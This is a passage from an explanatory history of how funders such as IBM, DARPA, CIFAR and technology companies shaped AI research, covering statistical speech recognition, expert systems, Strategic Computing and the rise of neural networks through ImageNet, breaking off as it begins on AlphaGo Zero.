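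P(words) was harder. The linguist Stan Petrick told the group, "Don't worry, I will just make a little grammar", and never did. They estimated the probability of each word from the two words before it, by counting three-word sequences, or trigrams, in a large body of text. If "sailed at" occurs 200 times in the text and "sailed at noon" occurs 30 times, the estimate for "noon" is 30/200, or 0.15. (Guessing the next word is also how today's language models are trained, with far more text and context.)

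Counting alone fails when a speaker uses a trigram that never occurs in the text. Its probability would be zero, and the recogniser would be bound to get it wrong. The group's remedy was to mix three estimates:

P(word) = λ₃ × f(word | previous two words) + λ₂ × f(word | previous word) + λ₁ × f(word).

Each f is a frequency in the text, and the λ weights add up to 1. A word that has never followed "sailed at" can still get some probability from how often it follows "at", or from how common it is overall.

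Around 1978 the group moved from artificial sentences to real IBM correspondence, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. By 1984 its system ran at close to the speed of speech, although users had to pause between words and train it on their own voices. The work needed a lot of computing, which suited IBM. One of the group's earlier programs, with a 1,000-word vocabulary, took about an hour to decode a sentence. Jelinek does not suggest that IBM's managers preferred statistics for that reason, and his own training is enough to explain the choice.

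ARPA had paid for a statistical system too. James Baker built Dragon, the 1974 program in the table, with hidden Markov models while he was a student at Carnegie Mellon. He then moved to IBM with Janet Baker, his wife and collaborator. Jelinek considered Dragon clearly the best system in the ARPA programme. Reddy's figures don't support that for 1976, when Harpy was far ahead, though the two systems were tested on different tasks. Jelinek was also writing more than thirty years later, and he illustrated the 1970s programme with sentences about warships that seem to come from a DARPA test of the 1980s. But Harpy's designers did borrow Dragon's idea of putting all the knowledge into one network, leaving out the probabilities of moving from one state to the next.

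### Charles Wayne and the common task method

The National Research Council says DARPA resumed large-scale funding for speech recognition in 1984. Liberman puts the restart in 1986 and credits it to a programme manager named Charles Wayne. DARPA was certainly doing some work in the field by February of that year, when it held a workshop in Palo Alto whose proceedings it published as *Speech Recognition* (1986).

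Wayne organised the work around the common task method. DARPA paid for recordings with correct transcripts for the groups to train on, and the tests used unseen recordings. The National Bureau of Standards, later renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, scored the tests as a neutral party. DARPA's managers and the researchers agreed on the scoring beforehand to avoid another dispute like the one in 1976. Many of the method's principles had already appeared in Bill Highleyman's 1959 thesis on recognising handwritten characters, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology*.

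Later writers explain the method as a way to reassure sceptics. In Liberman's account, it protected the programme against the "glamour and deceit" that Pierce had complained of, and gave managers a chart of progress to show their superiors. *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) states that no other kind of programme could have won funding in America at the time. That is plausible after what happened in 1976, but Kenneth Church was a researcher in the field, writing three decades later.

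In *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs* (1991), Wayne gives the purpose as developing technology that the Defense Department needed for a wide variety of applications. He mentions an emphasis on "objective performance evaluation" but expresses no preference for statistical methods. This fits DARPA's usual style as Alspector and Dietterich describe it in *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning* (2020). They write that the agency usually sets a challenge and leaves the method open.

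Researchers at first complained about being tested like schoolchildren. According to Liberman, people who had objected to two tests a year were eventually testing themselves every hour. In 1991 DARPA was funding ten groups to work on spoken language. AT&T took part without being paid, and laboratories from Britain and France also joined.

The statisticians also influenced what DARPA paid for. In 1987 Jelinek visited Wayne's superior, Jack Schwartz, to explain why the country needed a large shared collection of language data. Schwartz told Wayne to organise it. The resulting Linguistic Data Consortium, at the University of Pennsylvania, distributed many of the datasets for later tests. Liberman (2010), in *Fred Jelinek*, ranks Jelinek's promotion of competitive evaluation above his technical work. So although the tests were open to every method, a leading advocate of the statistical method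 had helped decide what data the entrants would get.

### What word error rate rewards

The standard measure was word error rate. The scorer lines up the system's output with a correct transcript, called the reference, and counts the words that the system replaced, left out or added:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference.

Suppose a traveller says "show me the morning flights from Boston to Denver" and the system writes "show me morning flights from Austin to Denver please". The system has deleted "the", substituted "Austin" for "Boston" and inserted "please". The word error rate is these three errors divided by the nine words spoken, or about 33 per cent.

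This measure suited statistical systems because they could be tuned directly to it. A researcher could change the λ weights, run the program again overnight and keep the change if the score improved by half a point. Shared recordings were also more useful to a program that estimated thousands of probabilities from them than to a linguist, who could only study them for ideas. Programs also got no credit for understanding. The 1971 target had given such credit, which helped Hearsay-II. With the more complex grammar, it got 42 per cent of sentences wrong in some respect but only 26 per cent wrong in meaning.

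The bias was only partial, because DARPA also ran a test of understanding, in which systems had to answer spoken questions about air travel. And if grammar had made transcripts much more accurate, systems that used it would have had better word error rates. The National Research Council notes that later researchers began adding syntax and meaning to statistical systems to improve them.

Error rates fell on one task after another, but DARPA kept replacing its tests with harder ones, so there is no single series of scores to follow. In Harpy's day, the task was to recognise sentences with a fixed grammar and a vocabulary of about a thousand words. By the mid-1990s, some recognisers had vocabularies of more than 65,000 words. The best systems at that time got roughly 7 per cent of words wrong in newspaper text read aloud and more than 40 per cent in recorded telephone conversations.

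### Objections to the tests

Karen Sparck Jones (2001), in *Automatic language and information processing*, accepted that DARPA's tests had improved speech recognition and helped the field converge on an effective technology. But she objected that hardly anyone wants a transcript for its own sake. People want to find a document or book a flight, and the tests were based on the assumption that more accurate transcripts would help them do so.

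If the system's only mistake in the flight request is to write "Austin" for "Boston", the word error rate is 11 per cent and the traveller gets the wrong flights. If it instead drops "the" and writes "flight" for "flights", the rate is 22 per cent but the traveller gets the right ones. A good system might also ask "Did you say Boston?", which a transcript score would not measure. For searching recordings, Sparck Jones preferred a measure that ignored word order and small words such as "of", since search programs usually discard them.

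Her argument is convincing for the 1990s, when recognisers were good enough to put into larger systems. It is weaker for 1986, when DARPA needed a number that nobody could dispute. Counting wrong words is much easier than agreeing on whether a traveller has been well served.

Church regretted what the tests did to the rest of the field. He had helped to bring statistical methods into research on written language, where DARPA also ran scored tests. Few papers in that area had a section on evaluation in the early 1990s, but nearly all did a decade later. He wrote that his group had wanted only "a seat at the table", but had succeeded so well that "there is no longer much room for anything else". *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports similar complaints about later tests of neural networks.

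### Whether statistics needed DARPA

In the mid-1980s, DARPA could choose between systems built on linguistic knowledge, like Hearsay-II, and statistical ones, like IBM's. It wanted results it could measure and defend, and statistical systems were better able to produce them. Nothing in Wayne's account suggests that DARPA meant to favour either approach.

Statistical methods would very probably have won in speech recognition without DARPA's tests. Dragon was more accurate than Hearsay-I in 1974, and IBM had its 5,000-word system by 1984, before Wayne's tests could have influenced it. Jelinek's group at IBM was "sure" that a grammatical model would beat its crude trigrams, and paid the University of Lancaster to mark up the structure of English sentences so that it could build one. The group also tried using parts of speech to help predict the next word, but this did not help. IBM's researchers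 reached these results without pressure from a DARPA test, although they needed a rich company that was willing to wait.

DARPA's tests mattered more for how quickly and how far the method spread. The National Research Council found that every participant rapidly adopted the most successful techniques, and that this "may also have narrowed" the range of approaches. The tests also influenced people who worked on written language, where the case for statistics was less settled. Bob Moore, a researcher trained in formal grammars, heard Jelinek speak in 1984 and was certain the approach could not be useful. He recalls in Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek* that he began to change his mind roughly five years later, after meeting Jelinek regularly at events including DARPA's workshops.

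## Expert systems, Strategic Computing and Japan's Fifth Generation, 1980–1993

While statistical methods were taking over speech recognition, symbolic AI was more popular with funders than ever. Companies bought rule-based programs called expert systems, and the Japanese and American governments each began a ten-year programme to build machines that could reason. By 1993 both programmes had ended without producing such a machine, and most companies had lost interest in expert systems.

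### How an expert system reasons

An expert system is a symbolic program that holds specialists' knowledge of one narrow field, mostly as if-then rules. Its builders interview the specialists and write down how they reach decisions. A separate part of the program, the inference engine, applies the rules to each new problem.

The best-known commercial example, XCON, worked out how to put together computers that customers had ordered. Here are three simplified rules of the kind it used:

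1. If the order has a disk drive but no controller for it, add a controller.
2. If a controller has no place yet and a cabinet has a free slot, put the controller there.
3. If a controller has no place yet and every cabinet is full, add a cabinet.

Suppose a customer orders a disk drive and one cabinet, and other parts already fill the cabinet. Rule 1 adds a controller. The cabinet has no room for it, so rule 3 adds a second cabinet. The second cabinet has a free slot, so rule 2 puts the controller there. None of the rules refers to another, so in principle a programmer can add a fourth without rewriting the first three.

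### XCON's savings and upkeep

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), then a large American computer maker, offered so many options that most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. Someone had to check that each order was complete and decide where every part went. DEC had tried and failed several times to write an ordinary program for this. At the end of 1978 it turned to John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who used a rule language from DARPA-funded research.

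McDermott reports in *The Formative Years* that the first version of the program, then called R1, had about 250 rules and could handle simple orders. Five months later it had 750, because special cases took twice as much knowledge as the basic task. In a test on 50 real orders, it made 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. DEC's experts thought it would probably do better than the staff then doing the job, whose attention sometimes lapsed. The company began using it regularly in January 1980, after less than a year's work by one person.

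According to Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), DEC estimated in the mid-1980s that XCON was saving it $40 million a year. *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a university teaching page, puts the figure at $25 million and reports that XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy.

But DEC kept changing its products, and each change required new rules. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway 1987) reported that XCON had reached 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. XCON still performed well, but it was getting harder to change, so DEC developed a new rule language and began rewriting the program in it. Wright (1993) gives a similar rate of change and describes the upkeep as expensive.

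Part of the difficulty probably came from how the program chose between rules. If two rules applied and one was a special case of the other, the program used the more specific one. A new rule could therefore override an old one in some situations, and a programmer had to foresee those situations. This was manageable with 250 rules but much harder with 6,200.

According to Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, XCON was for several years the only expert system in commercial use that other companies could judge the technology by. It was an unusually favorable example, since McDermott called the task "a perfect size" and thought the project would probably have failed if he had started with DEC's older line of computers, which had more than ten times as many parts.

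### Japan's Fifth Generation and the American reply

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982. It chose logic programming, a form of symbolic AI in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer searches for a proof of the answer. Such searches can be very slow, so the project also designed computers specially for logic programs, with many processors working in parallel.

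The ministry spent about $400 million over ten years. Its engineers got the parallel machines working, but few companies wanted them, and in 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone. Roland and Shiman credit the project with strengthening Japanese computer research, but conclude that America's lead in AI and software grew during the same decade.

Japan's Fifth Generation project alarmed Congress in 1983, which helped DARPA win support for its own programme, the Strategic Computing Initiative. Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office, had already cited the Japanese plans in his first draft of the proposal in September 1982. Kahn wanted to fund better chips, parallel computers and AI software, and let researchers discover what these made possible. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought Congress would pay only for something the armed forces could use. The plan published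 in October 1983 included a demonstration for each service: a driverless vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and a planning system for the Navy.

DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on computing research over the next ten years, much of it on hardware. In 1986, for example, the AI research programme got $19.8 million, while the whole initiative had about $104 million available. Roland and Shiman began their history under contract to DARPA and finished it after losing the agency's support, so they saw more of its records than most outsiders could and had little reason to flatter it.

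### The three demonstrations

The plan called for an autonomous land vehicle that could scout 50 kilometres across country at up to 60 kilometres an hour. Clinton Kelly, who managed the project, asked vision researchers what they could achieve by when, and "sort of added twenty percent" to their answers. The aerospace company Martin Marietta built the vehicle near Denver. In May 1985 it followed a kilometre of paved road at about 3.5 kilometres an hour. It had trouble with shadows and patches of fresh asphalt, and one program for finding the road worked only on flat ground.

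In the summer of 1987 the vehicle drove across country on a route it had chosen from a digital map, which no autonomous vehicle had done before. By November it was averaging 14 kilometres an hour on a road and could steer around plastic dustbins. But the Army had never shown much interest. One officer complained that anything so large, slow and white would be an easy target. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988.

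The pilot's associate was to consist of five expert systems that would help plan a mission, judge threats, choose tactics, watch for faults in the aircraft and communicate with the pilot. A team led by Lockheed gave an impressive demonstration in March 1988. DARPA then told the Air Force to stop experimenting and produce something ready to install, using existing computers. The final demonstration, in June 1992, was officially an "unqualified success". Captain Carl Lizza, an Air Force scientist on the project, considered it a failure and called the behaviour of the cockpit displays "anything but intelligent or intuitive". No such system was in operational use by the end of the 1990s.

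Naval battle management did best. At the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii, an expert system called FRESH tracked which ships were ready and helped assign them. By 1987 it could do in 90 minutes what took the staff 15 hours, and the Navy was using it routinely. A second system, on the aircraft carrier Carl Vinson, was useful but could not keep up with events in real time. Its designers at Carnegie Mellon lacked security clearance, so they had to build it around invented data and guess what the Navy would put in. The Navy ended up with two useful expert systems at its headquarters, out of five planned.

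The Navy succeeded partly because its officers tested each version and asked for changes. The task also suited rules, since someone could type in the facts about a ship's fuel and repairs. An autonomous vehicle has to get its facts from camera images, and nobody could write rules that did this reliably in all weather.

### The search for a general expert system

All three demonstrations were supposed to use a general-purpose expert system, into which a user could load the knowledge for any job. The best expert systems of 1983 had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them a second. DARPA's plan called for a system with 30,000 rules that could apply 12,000 a second. The agency hired two small Californian companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, which the expert-system pioneer Edward Feigenbaum had helped to found. Teknowledge's product was late and fell short of the design. IntelliCorp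 developed many of the parts but could not make them work together. Both companies went back to building systems for one customer at a time.

Jack Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University, took over DARPA's computing office in September 1987 and soon began cutting AI and robotics, whose combined funding fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. He had explained his reasons in a 1987 encyclopedia article, arguing that expert systems owed their success to clever programming for particular tasks and that AI had found no general principle behind them. He later compared the quest for AI to rowing to the moon, which no number of oarsmen could achieve. Schwartz had also worked on a parallel computer of his own, and he protected DARPA's spending on parallel computing. Like Licklider, he favoured the research he knew, but his criticism of expert systems proved accurate.

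Congress and new deficit rules cut the initiative's budget in 1986, and some insiders blamed the failure on those cuts. The cuts delayed the parallel computers that the demonstrations needed, but they hardly affected AI research, whose budget fell by $1.7 million that year and was higher than before by 1987. Frederick Hayes-Roth, who had led Teknowledge's work, did not blame the budget. In 1993 he wrote that the expert-system technology of the time had "no hope of producing a robust and general human-like intelligence".

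### Why Lisp machines disappeared

Symbolic AI also had its own hardware, the Lisp machine, which was a single-user computer with a processor designed to run LISP. LISP programs constantly check whether an item is a number, a word or a list. Lisp machines had special circuits that did this faster than ordinary computers of about 1980.

Only AI programmers needed the Lisp machines' special circuits, so the manufacturers had few customers to share the cost of each new design. Makers of general-purpose workstations sold to engineers and scientists in many fields and could afford to improve their machines faster. By the late 1980s workstations ran Lisp well enough, and other software too, so the market for Lisp machines collapsed. DARPA had been buying Lisp machines for its researchers just as the field was moving to workstations.

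Customers were also turning away from LISP. General Motors, an investor in Teknowledge, wanted its expert systems in C, which ran on almost any computer. DARPA's second contract with Teknowledge barred the company from spending the agency's money on translating its software from LISP, so Teknowledge paid for the work itself.

### DARPA's turn to neural networks

In 1986 the psychologist David Rumelhart and his colleagues Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed in Nature how back-propagation could train a network with several layers. Rosenblatt and Widrow had been unable to solve this problem in the 1960s. In 1987 DARPA commissioned a study of neural networks, which Widrow directed.

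In 1988 DARPA proposed to spend $390 million on neural networks over eight years. *Military Funding*, a student's web page based on an essay by Tyler Folsom, lists the intended uses as seven sonar, radar and infrared systems. DARPA hoped to have a system as intelligent as a bee within five years. Its deputy director, Craig Fields, said bees "are pretty smart compared to smart weapons". Another official said that "the future of machine intelligence is not AI", evidently meaning symbolic AI.

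The $390 million was a proposal, and DARPA probably spent far less. The plan would have cost almost $49 million a year, far more than the computing office's whole budget for AI and robotics in 1989. Schwartz began funding some neural network research from that shrinking budget, but Roland and Shiman found that DARPA's interest had faded again before Strategic Computing ended.

The historian Thomas Haigh shows in *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, that most of the neural network revival took place away from the big AI centres DARPA had built up. Hinton left Carnegie Mellon for Toronto, partly because he objected to American computer scientists working on President Reagan's missile defence programme. Bell Labs trained networks to read handwritten digits, using examples from the US Postal Service, which wanted to read ZIP codes automatically. In 1996 a manufacturer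 built this technology into machines that read cheques.

### What the money could not buy

In 1983, symbolic AI had no strong rival for most of the jobs DARPA had in mind. Multilayer neural networks were not yet practical, and statistical methods had proved themselves mainly in speech. XCON was in daily use, Japan was investing in the same paradigm, and DARPA's 1983 plan treated expert systems as a working technology that needed faster computers. These circumstances are enough to explain DARPA's preference for rules. By 1988, neural networks had become a rival and already showed promise in autonomous driving, one of Strategic Computing's own fields. Strategic Computing had discounted them, but Carnegie Mellon's later vehicle, Navlab II, used them and drove at up to 100 kilometres an hour on a highway.

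More money would probably not have saved expert systems as a route to general intelligence. Strategic Computing is imperfect evidence for this, because its budget was unstable and its deadlines pushed contractors towards whatever already worked. Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher at Carnegie Mellon, complained that the vehicle project was "too much demo-driven". XCON is better evidence, because it already worked and DEC was willing to fund it and had a financial reason to keep improving it, yet DEC still struggled to keep the rules up to date.

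Rules survived in narrower jobs. Companies kept using them in the 1990s under the name "business logic", and a DARPA-funded planning program called DART helped the American military organise transport for the 1991 Gulf War. The patrons of the 1980s could pay for thousands of rules and for special computers to run them, but every rule had to come from a person who knew the answer, and the work of adding and correcting rules grew with the system. Patrons can keep a paradigm going for years despite such a weakness, but paying for more of the same work cannot remove it.

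## Company laboratories and the return of neural networks, 2004–2020

At the start of the 2000s, banks used neural networks to read cheques, but most machine-learning researchers preferred other statistical methods, which were easier to train and had a tidier mathematical theory. Less than twenty years later, neural networks dominated the field. A small Canadian programme had supported their leading advocates, video-game players had paid for the development of chips that turned out to suit neural networks, and companies had invested large sums once the method began to outperform its rivals.

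### CIFAR's small grants

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) is a charity that supports groups of researchers working on long-term questions. Geoffrey Hinton became a fellow in 1987, when he moved to Toronto. He later told CIFAR in an interview that he came "partly" because of the fellowship, which fits with his other motive, his dislike of American military research. In 2019 he went further, saying he would never have moved without CIFAR. But Canadian Healthcare Technology (2019) quoted that remark in a report on Ontario's decision to stop paying CIFAR $4 million a year, so he had a reason to stress the institute's importance.

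In 2004 Hinton, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and others persuaded CIFAR to start a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. The whole programme cost about $1 million a year for ten years, at most half of what ARPA had given its favoured researchers each year in the 1960s.

The programme's original aims, quoted in Sandusky's (2024) *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*, were to understand how the brain learns and interprets what it sees, and to build computers "capable of learning in ways similar to humans". The researchers did not promise a product. Early members included Yann LeCun, who had worked on handwritten digit recognition at Bell Labs, and Andrew Ng of Stanford. In 2005 the programme held a week-long summer school for 28 participants. According to CIFAR's *Learning in Machines & Brains*, CIFAR renewed its support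 in 2008, four years before neural networks had their great success in computer vision.

Sandusky was writing for CIFAR, which naturally credits itself with much of that success. Universities and Canada's research council also supported Hinton's work. CIFAR's particular contribution was probably to keep a scattered minority of researchers in contact.

In 2006 Hinton and two colleagues published a way to train deep networks one layer at a time. The first layer learned patterns in unlabelled pictures, the second learned patterns in the first layer's output, and so on. Back-propagation then adjusted all the layers together, using labelled examples. The method gave the network a better starting point than random weights. It revived interest in deep networks, although researchers later found they didn't need it when they had enough labelled examples and computing power.

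### Why game chips suit neural networks

As in the perceptron, each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results. Suppose a layer has two units and processes two pictures, each with two pixels. The numbers in brackets below are the brightness of the pixels and the weights of the units.

| | Unit A (1, 4) | Unit B (3, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Picture 1 (2, 1) | 2×1 + 1×4 = 6 | 2×3 + 1×(−1) = 5 |
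| Picture 2 (0, 3) | 0×1 + 3×4 = 12 | 0×3 + 3×(−1) = −3 |

A table of numbers like this is called a matrix. Multiplying the matrix of pictures by the matrix of weights gives all four sums. None of the sums depends on another, so four processors could do them at the same time. With 100 pictures, 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units, there are 100,000 separate sums, each with 1,000 multiplications.

An ordinary processor of 2010 had a few powerful cores, which could do only a small number of these sums at once. Graphics chips had hundreds of simple ones, because a game must calculate the colour of about two million pixels many times a second, and the calculation is much the same for each pixel. Matrix multiplication also makes good use of a chip's memory, because the chip can fetch a weight once and apply it to all 100 pictures. Fetching a number often takes longer than multiplying it. A symbolic program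 gains much less from a graphics chip because it does different things depending on the conditions it tests, and the chip's cores work best when they all follow the same instructions.

In 2007 the chipmaker Nvidia released software that made it easier to use its graphics chips for other calculations. Two years later Ng and two colleagues at Stanford reported training one kind of deep network up to 70 times faster on a graphics chip than on an ordinary processor. CIFAR could not have commissioned such hardware, since by Hooker's estimate a new chip costs several times the programme's ten-year budget.

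### The ImageNet result of 2012

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues began at Princeton University and continued at Stanford. They paid people online to check what each picture showed. From 2010 they used part of the collection for a yearly contest run by the common task method. The contest had about 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 categories. A program could name five categories for each test picture, and the judges counted an error if none was right.

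The leading programs in 2010 and 2011 used hand-designed features, such as descriptions of edges and textures. A statistical method then learned which features went with which category. The best error rate fell from about 28 per cent in 2010 to about 26 per cent in 2011.

In 2012 Hinton's students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a neural network, later known as AlexNet, that learned its own features from the pictures. It had eight layers and 60 million weights. Their best entry, which combined several networks, had an error rate of 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the next team. Some of those networks had trained on extra pictures. Without the extra pictures, the error rate was 16.4 per cent. Training one network took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580s, gaming cards that cost roughly $500 each.

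The size of the dataset helped the neural network, which had 60 million weights and would have had trouble learning from a few thousand pictures. Dotan and Milli's imaginary example, in which the number of training pictures decides which of two models wins, describes this contest fairly well. Li's team had built a test that suited neural networks, though it had not set out to favour them.

### What companies wanted

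Companies began adopting neural networks before the ImageNet result, starting with speech recognition. From 2009 Hinton's students worked with Microsoft to add a deep network to a statistical recogniser, where it estimated how well the sound fitted each possible word. In 2011 Microsoft researchers reported that this cut the word error rate on recorded telephone conversations from 27.4 to 18.5 per cent. Google put a neural network into the speech recogniser on its Android phones in 2012. The change was relatively cheap because the companies could keep the rest of their systems.

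The ImageNet result set off a competition among companies to hire the researchers. The Chinese search company Baidu offered Hinton about $12 million, and he decided to find out what others would pay. He formed a company with Krizhevsky and Sutskever that had no products and no other staff, and in December 2012 he auctioned it from a hotel at Lake Tahoe. The bidders were Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, a London start-up that Google later bought. Hinton stopped the bidding at $44 million and sold to Google because he wanted to work there. The price was about four times what CIFAR's programme cost over ten years.

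A year later Facebook hired LeCun to run a new AI laboratory, and he kept a post at New York University. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) cites a count of 180 professors whom companies hired away from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. Companies could offer some AI researchers millions of dollars a year, as well as data and computing that few universities had.

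Better predictions were worth a great deal to these companies. A search engine usually charges an advertiser when someone clicks, so its expected income from showing an advertisement is

price per click × probability of a click.

Suppose one advertiser pays $2 a click and 1 per cent of users click, while another pays 50 cents and 5 per cent click. The first advertisement earns 2 cents each time it appears and the second earns 2.5 cents. If the company's program wrongly predicts that 3 per cent of users will click the second advertisement, it shows the first and loses half a cent. Over a billion showings, that mistake costs $5 million. The company does not need to know why people click, so it has little reason to prefer a program with readable rules.

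Google disclosed in 2015 that a neural network was helping it interpret search queries. In 2016 it began moving its translation service from a phrase-based statistical system to a neural network. In Google's tests, human judges found that the new system made about 60 per cent fewer errors on average.

Demand from users also led Google to design its own chip. Its engineers calculated in 2013 that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the company would have to double its data centres to run neural networks for speech. The chip, the Tensor Processing Unit, went into service in 2015 and could do 65,536 small multiplications at once.

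### Unequal access to computing

To find out who gained from this change, Ahmed and Wahed collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences held between 2000 and 2019. Ten of the conferences were on AI and the other 47 on subjects such as software engineering. The researchers treated the 2012 ImageNet result as a shock that affected only the AI conferences. They used the other conferences to estimate how many papers each type of organisation would have published at the AI conferences without it.

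| Organisations | Change in papers per AI conference per year |
|---|---|
| 46 large technology companies | +44 |
| Other very large companies | No clear change |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40 |
| Universities ranked 51–200 | No clear change |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −6 |

Most of the companies' extra papers had university co-authors, usually from the top 50 universities. No such jump appeared in tests that falsely dated the shock to 2009 or treated software engineering as the affected field.

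This is good evidence that large technology companies and leading universities pulled ahead after 2012. It is weaker evidence that computing was the reason, since the same companies also had more data and paid higher salaries. The ImageNet result was also not a complete surprise, because neural networks had already done well in speech recognition. But the gap between these institutions and the rest was small until about 2014 and widened rapidly after 2016, as researchers began training on many chips at once. That timing supports computing as the explanation.

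### Measuring the range of research

In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022) studied the range of topics in AI research. They started from 1.84 million papers that scientists had posted online up to August 2020, often before peer review, and picked out those on AI. A program grouped words that appeared together in the abstracts into 750 topics, of which they discarded 193, mostly collections of stock academic phrases.

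They measured diversity in three ways. The first was how evenly papers were spread over the topics. The second was how different the topics were from each other, however few papers each had. The third combined the two. In its simplest form, it adds up, for every pair of topics,

share of topic 1 × share of topic 2 × distance between them.

If a field divides its papers equally between two topics, the product of their shares is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If 90 per cent of papers are on one topic, the product is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The field still has both topics, but it is less diverse because one has become marginal.

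Diversity rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from about 2017 on the first and third measures. On the second, it rose and levelled off earlier. Some further checks showed a decline at the end. "Narrowing" is therefore a strong word for these results, because AI research was more varied in 2020 than in 2012. Neural networks had spread into many new applications in the meantime. But topics linked to symbolic methods lost ground, as did statistical methods other than deep networks, to a lesser extent.

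Papers with company authors covered a narrower range of topics than other papers on every measure. Companies published relatively more on advertising, recommendations and graphics chips, and universities more on medical scans, epidemics and law. The difference is less certain between individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 of them, allowing for how much each published, and made 18 estimates of how being a company affected an organisation's range. Only five clearly show a narrower range for companies, given the margin of error. Some of the narrowest organisations were universities, including MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, which all work closely with companies.

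Company papers also received about twice as many citations, even after adjusting for topic and year. This could mean that companies lead other researchers towards their own interests, or that they hire people who were going to write influential papers anyway. Klinger and colleagues call their work descriptive and do not claim to have shown a cause.

### Company ties among influential papers

Company involvement looks much greater in studies of the most influential papers. For the thesis *Automating Ambiguity* (Birhane, 2021), Abeba Birhane and colleagues read 100 of the most cited papers from two leading machine-learning conferences, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019. The share with a tie to a company, through an author's employer or funding, rose from 43 per cent (45 in a later revision) to 79 per cent. In the later years 81 per cent of the papers had ties to universities,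 so most involved both.

Counts of all papers give lower and less consistent figures. *Industry and Academic Research in Computer Vision* (2021) collects several from the same two conferences. In one count, 45 per cent of papers at one conference in 2018 had company authors. In another, 22.2 per cent of papers across both conferences in 2019 did, with no sign of a monopoly. Birhane's figure of 79 per cent is higher partly because it includes funding and because the most cited papers are more likely to come from companies, so it does not mean that companies controlled 79 per cent of the research.

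A researcher can also depend on companies without working for one. Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023), in *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, examined 100 papers from a 2022 conference on language processing. Of these, 87 used a model that someone else had already trained, and nearly all such models came from companies. Universities and companies claimed almost equal numbers of record scores, so academics could still compete, mostly by building on what companies had released. Aitken and colleagues say these findings do not prove that companies have captured the field.

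Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, asked whether academics had come to work like company researchers. The study covered about 9,250 papers with published code. Nearly 80 per cent came from purely academic teams, 15.5 per cent from mixed teams and 5 per cent from companies alone. Academic teams covered more topics and were more likely to formally publish their papers. Mixed teams chose topics much as companies did. Houssard concludes that any convergence is happening through mixed teams, while purely academic work remains distinct. But academics who already share a company's interests are more likely to work with it, so the collaboration may not have changed their choice of topics.

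Companies lead most clearly in building large models. Aitken and colleagues cite an estimate that industry's share of these rose from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses a broader list of notable models, which Epoch AI selects by hand. Companies alone produced 87 of the 95 models on the list for 2025, or 91.6 per cent. Five came from companies and universities together, and only one from a university alone. Developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95, which makes it harder for outsiders to repeat or vary the work.

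The movement of researchers into industry may be reversing. Houssard cites earlier work showing that about 70 per cent of people with new AI doctorates went into industry. According to Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026 (9th edition)* (2026), a summary of the same Stanford report, the number of new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada rose by 22 per cent from 2022 to 2024, and the additional graduates took academic jobs.

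### Did the field narrow because one method worked?

Researchers may have converged on neural networks simply because they worked better than the alternatives. Klinger and colleagues allow for this, noting that some of the diversity in university research may come from inertia or from a lack of the skills and equipment needed for newer methods.

The order of events supports this explanation for the initial switch. Hinton's students cut the ImageNet error rate by more than a third with two gaming graphics cards, and the auction came afterwards. Microsoft and Google adopted neural networks for speech because they made fewer mistakes than the companies' existing systems. Neural networks would very probably have taken over computer vision without CIFAR, perhaps a year or two later and with Canada playing a smaller part. A Swiss group outside CIFAR's programme had already won a contest for recognising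 traffic signs in 2011 with networks trained on graphics chips.

The problems companies chose to work on are easier to explain by what their customers paid for than by the success of neural networks. Neural networks work well on medical scans, yet companies published relatively little on scans and a great deal on advertising.

Company money also makes later comparisons between methods harder to interpret. By the late 2010s a neural network could use thousands of chips, and no funder was spending similar amounts on symbolic programs or other statistical methods. Those methods might have gained little from such spending, as XCON's maintenance problems suggest. The 2012 contest was a much fairer test than these later comparisons, because most of the losing teams could have afforded the winner's equipment.

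## Game-playing agents and Microsoft's refusal to pay for them, 2010–2019

Two laboratories were training neural networks to play games while technology companies were using them to place advertisements and recognise speech. DeepMind, in London, worked on Atari games and Go. Google bought it and covered its losses. OpenAI, in San Francisco, worked on the video game Dota 2 and asked Microsoft for about $300 million worth of computing. Microsoft refused, and its executives explained why in emails that a lawsuit has since made public.

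### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go

Both laboratories relied on self-play, in which a program improves by playing against itself, as Samuel's checkers program had done. The clearest modern example is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in Nature in October 2017. DeepMind gave it the rules of Go but no human games to learn from.

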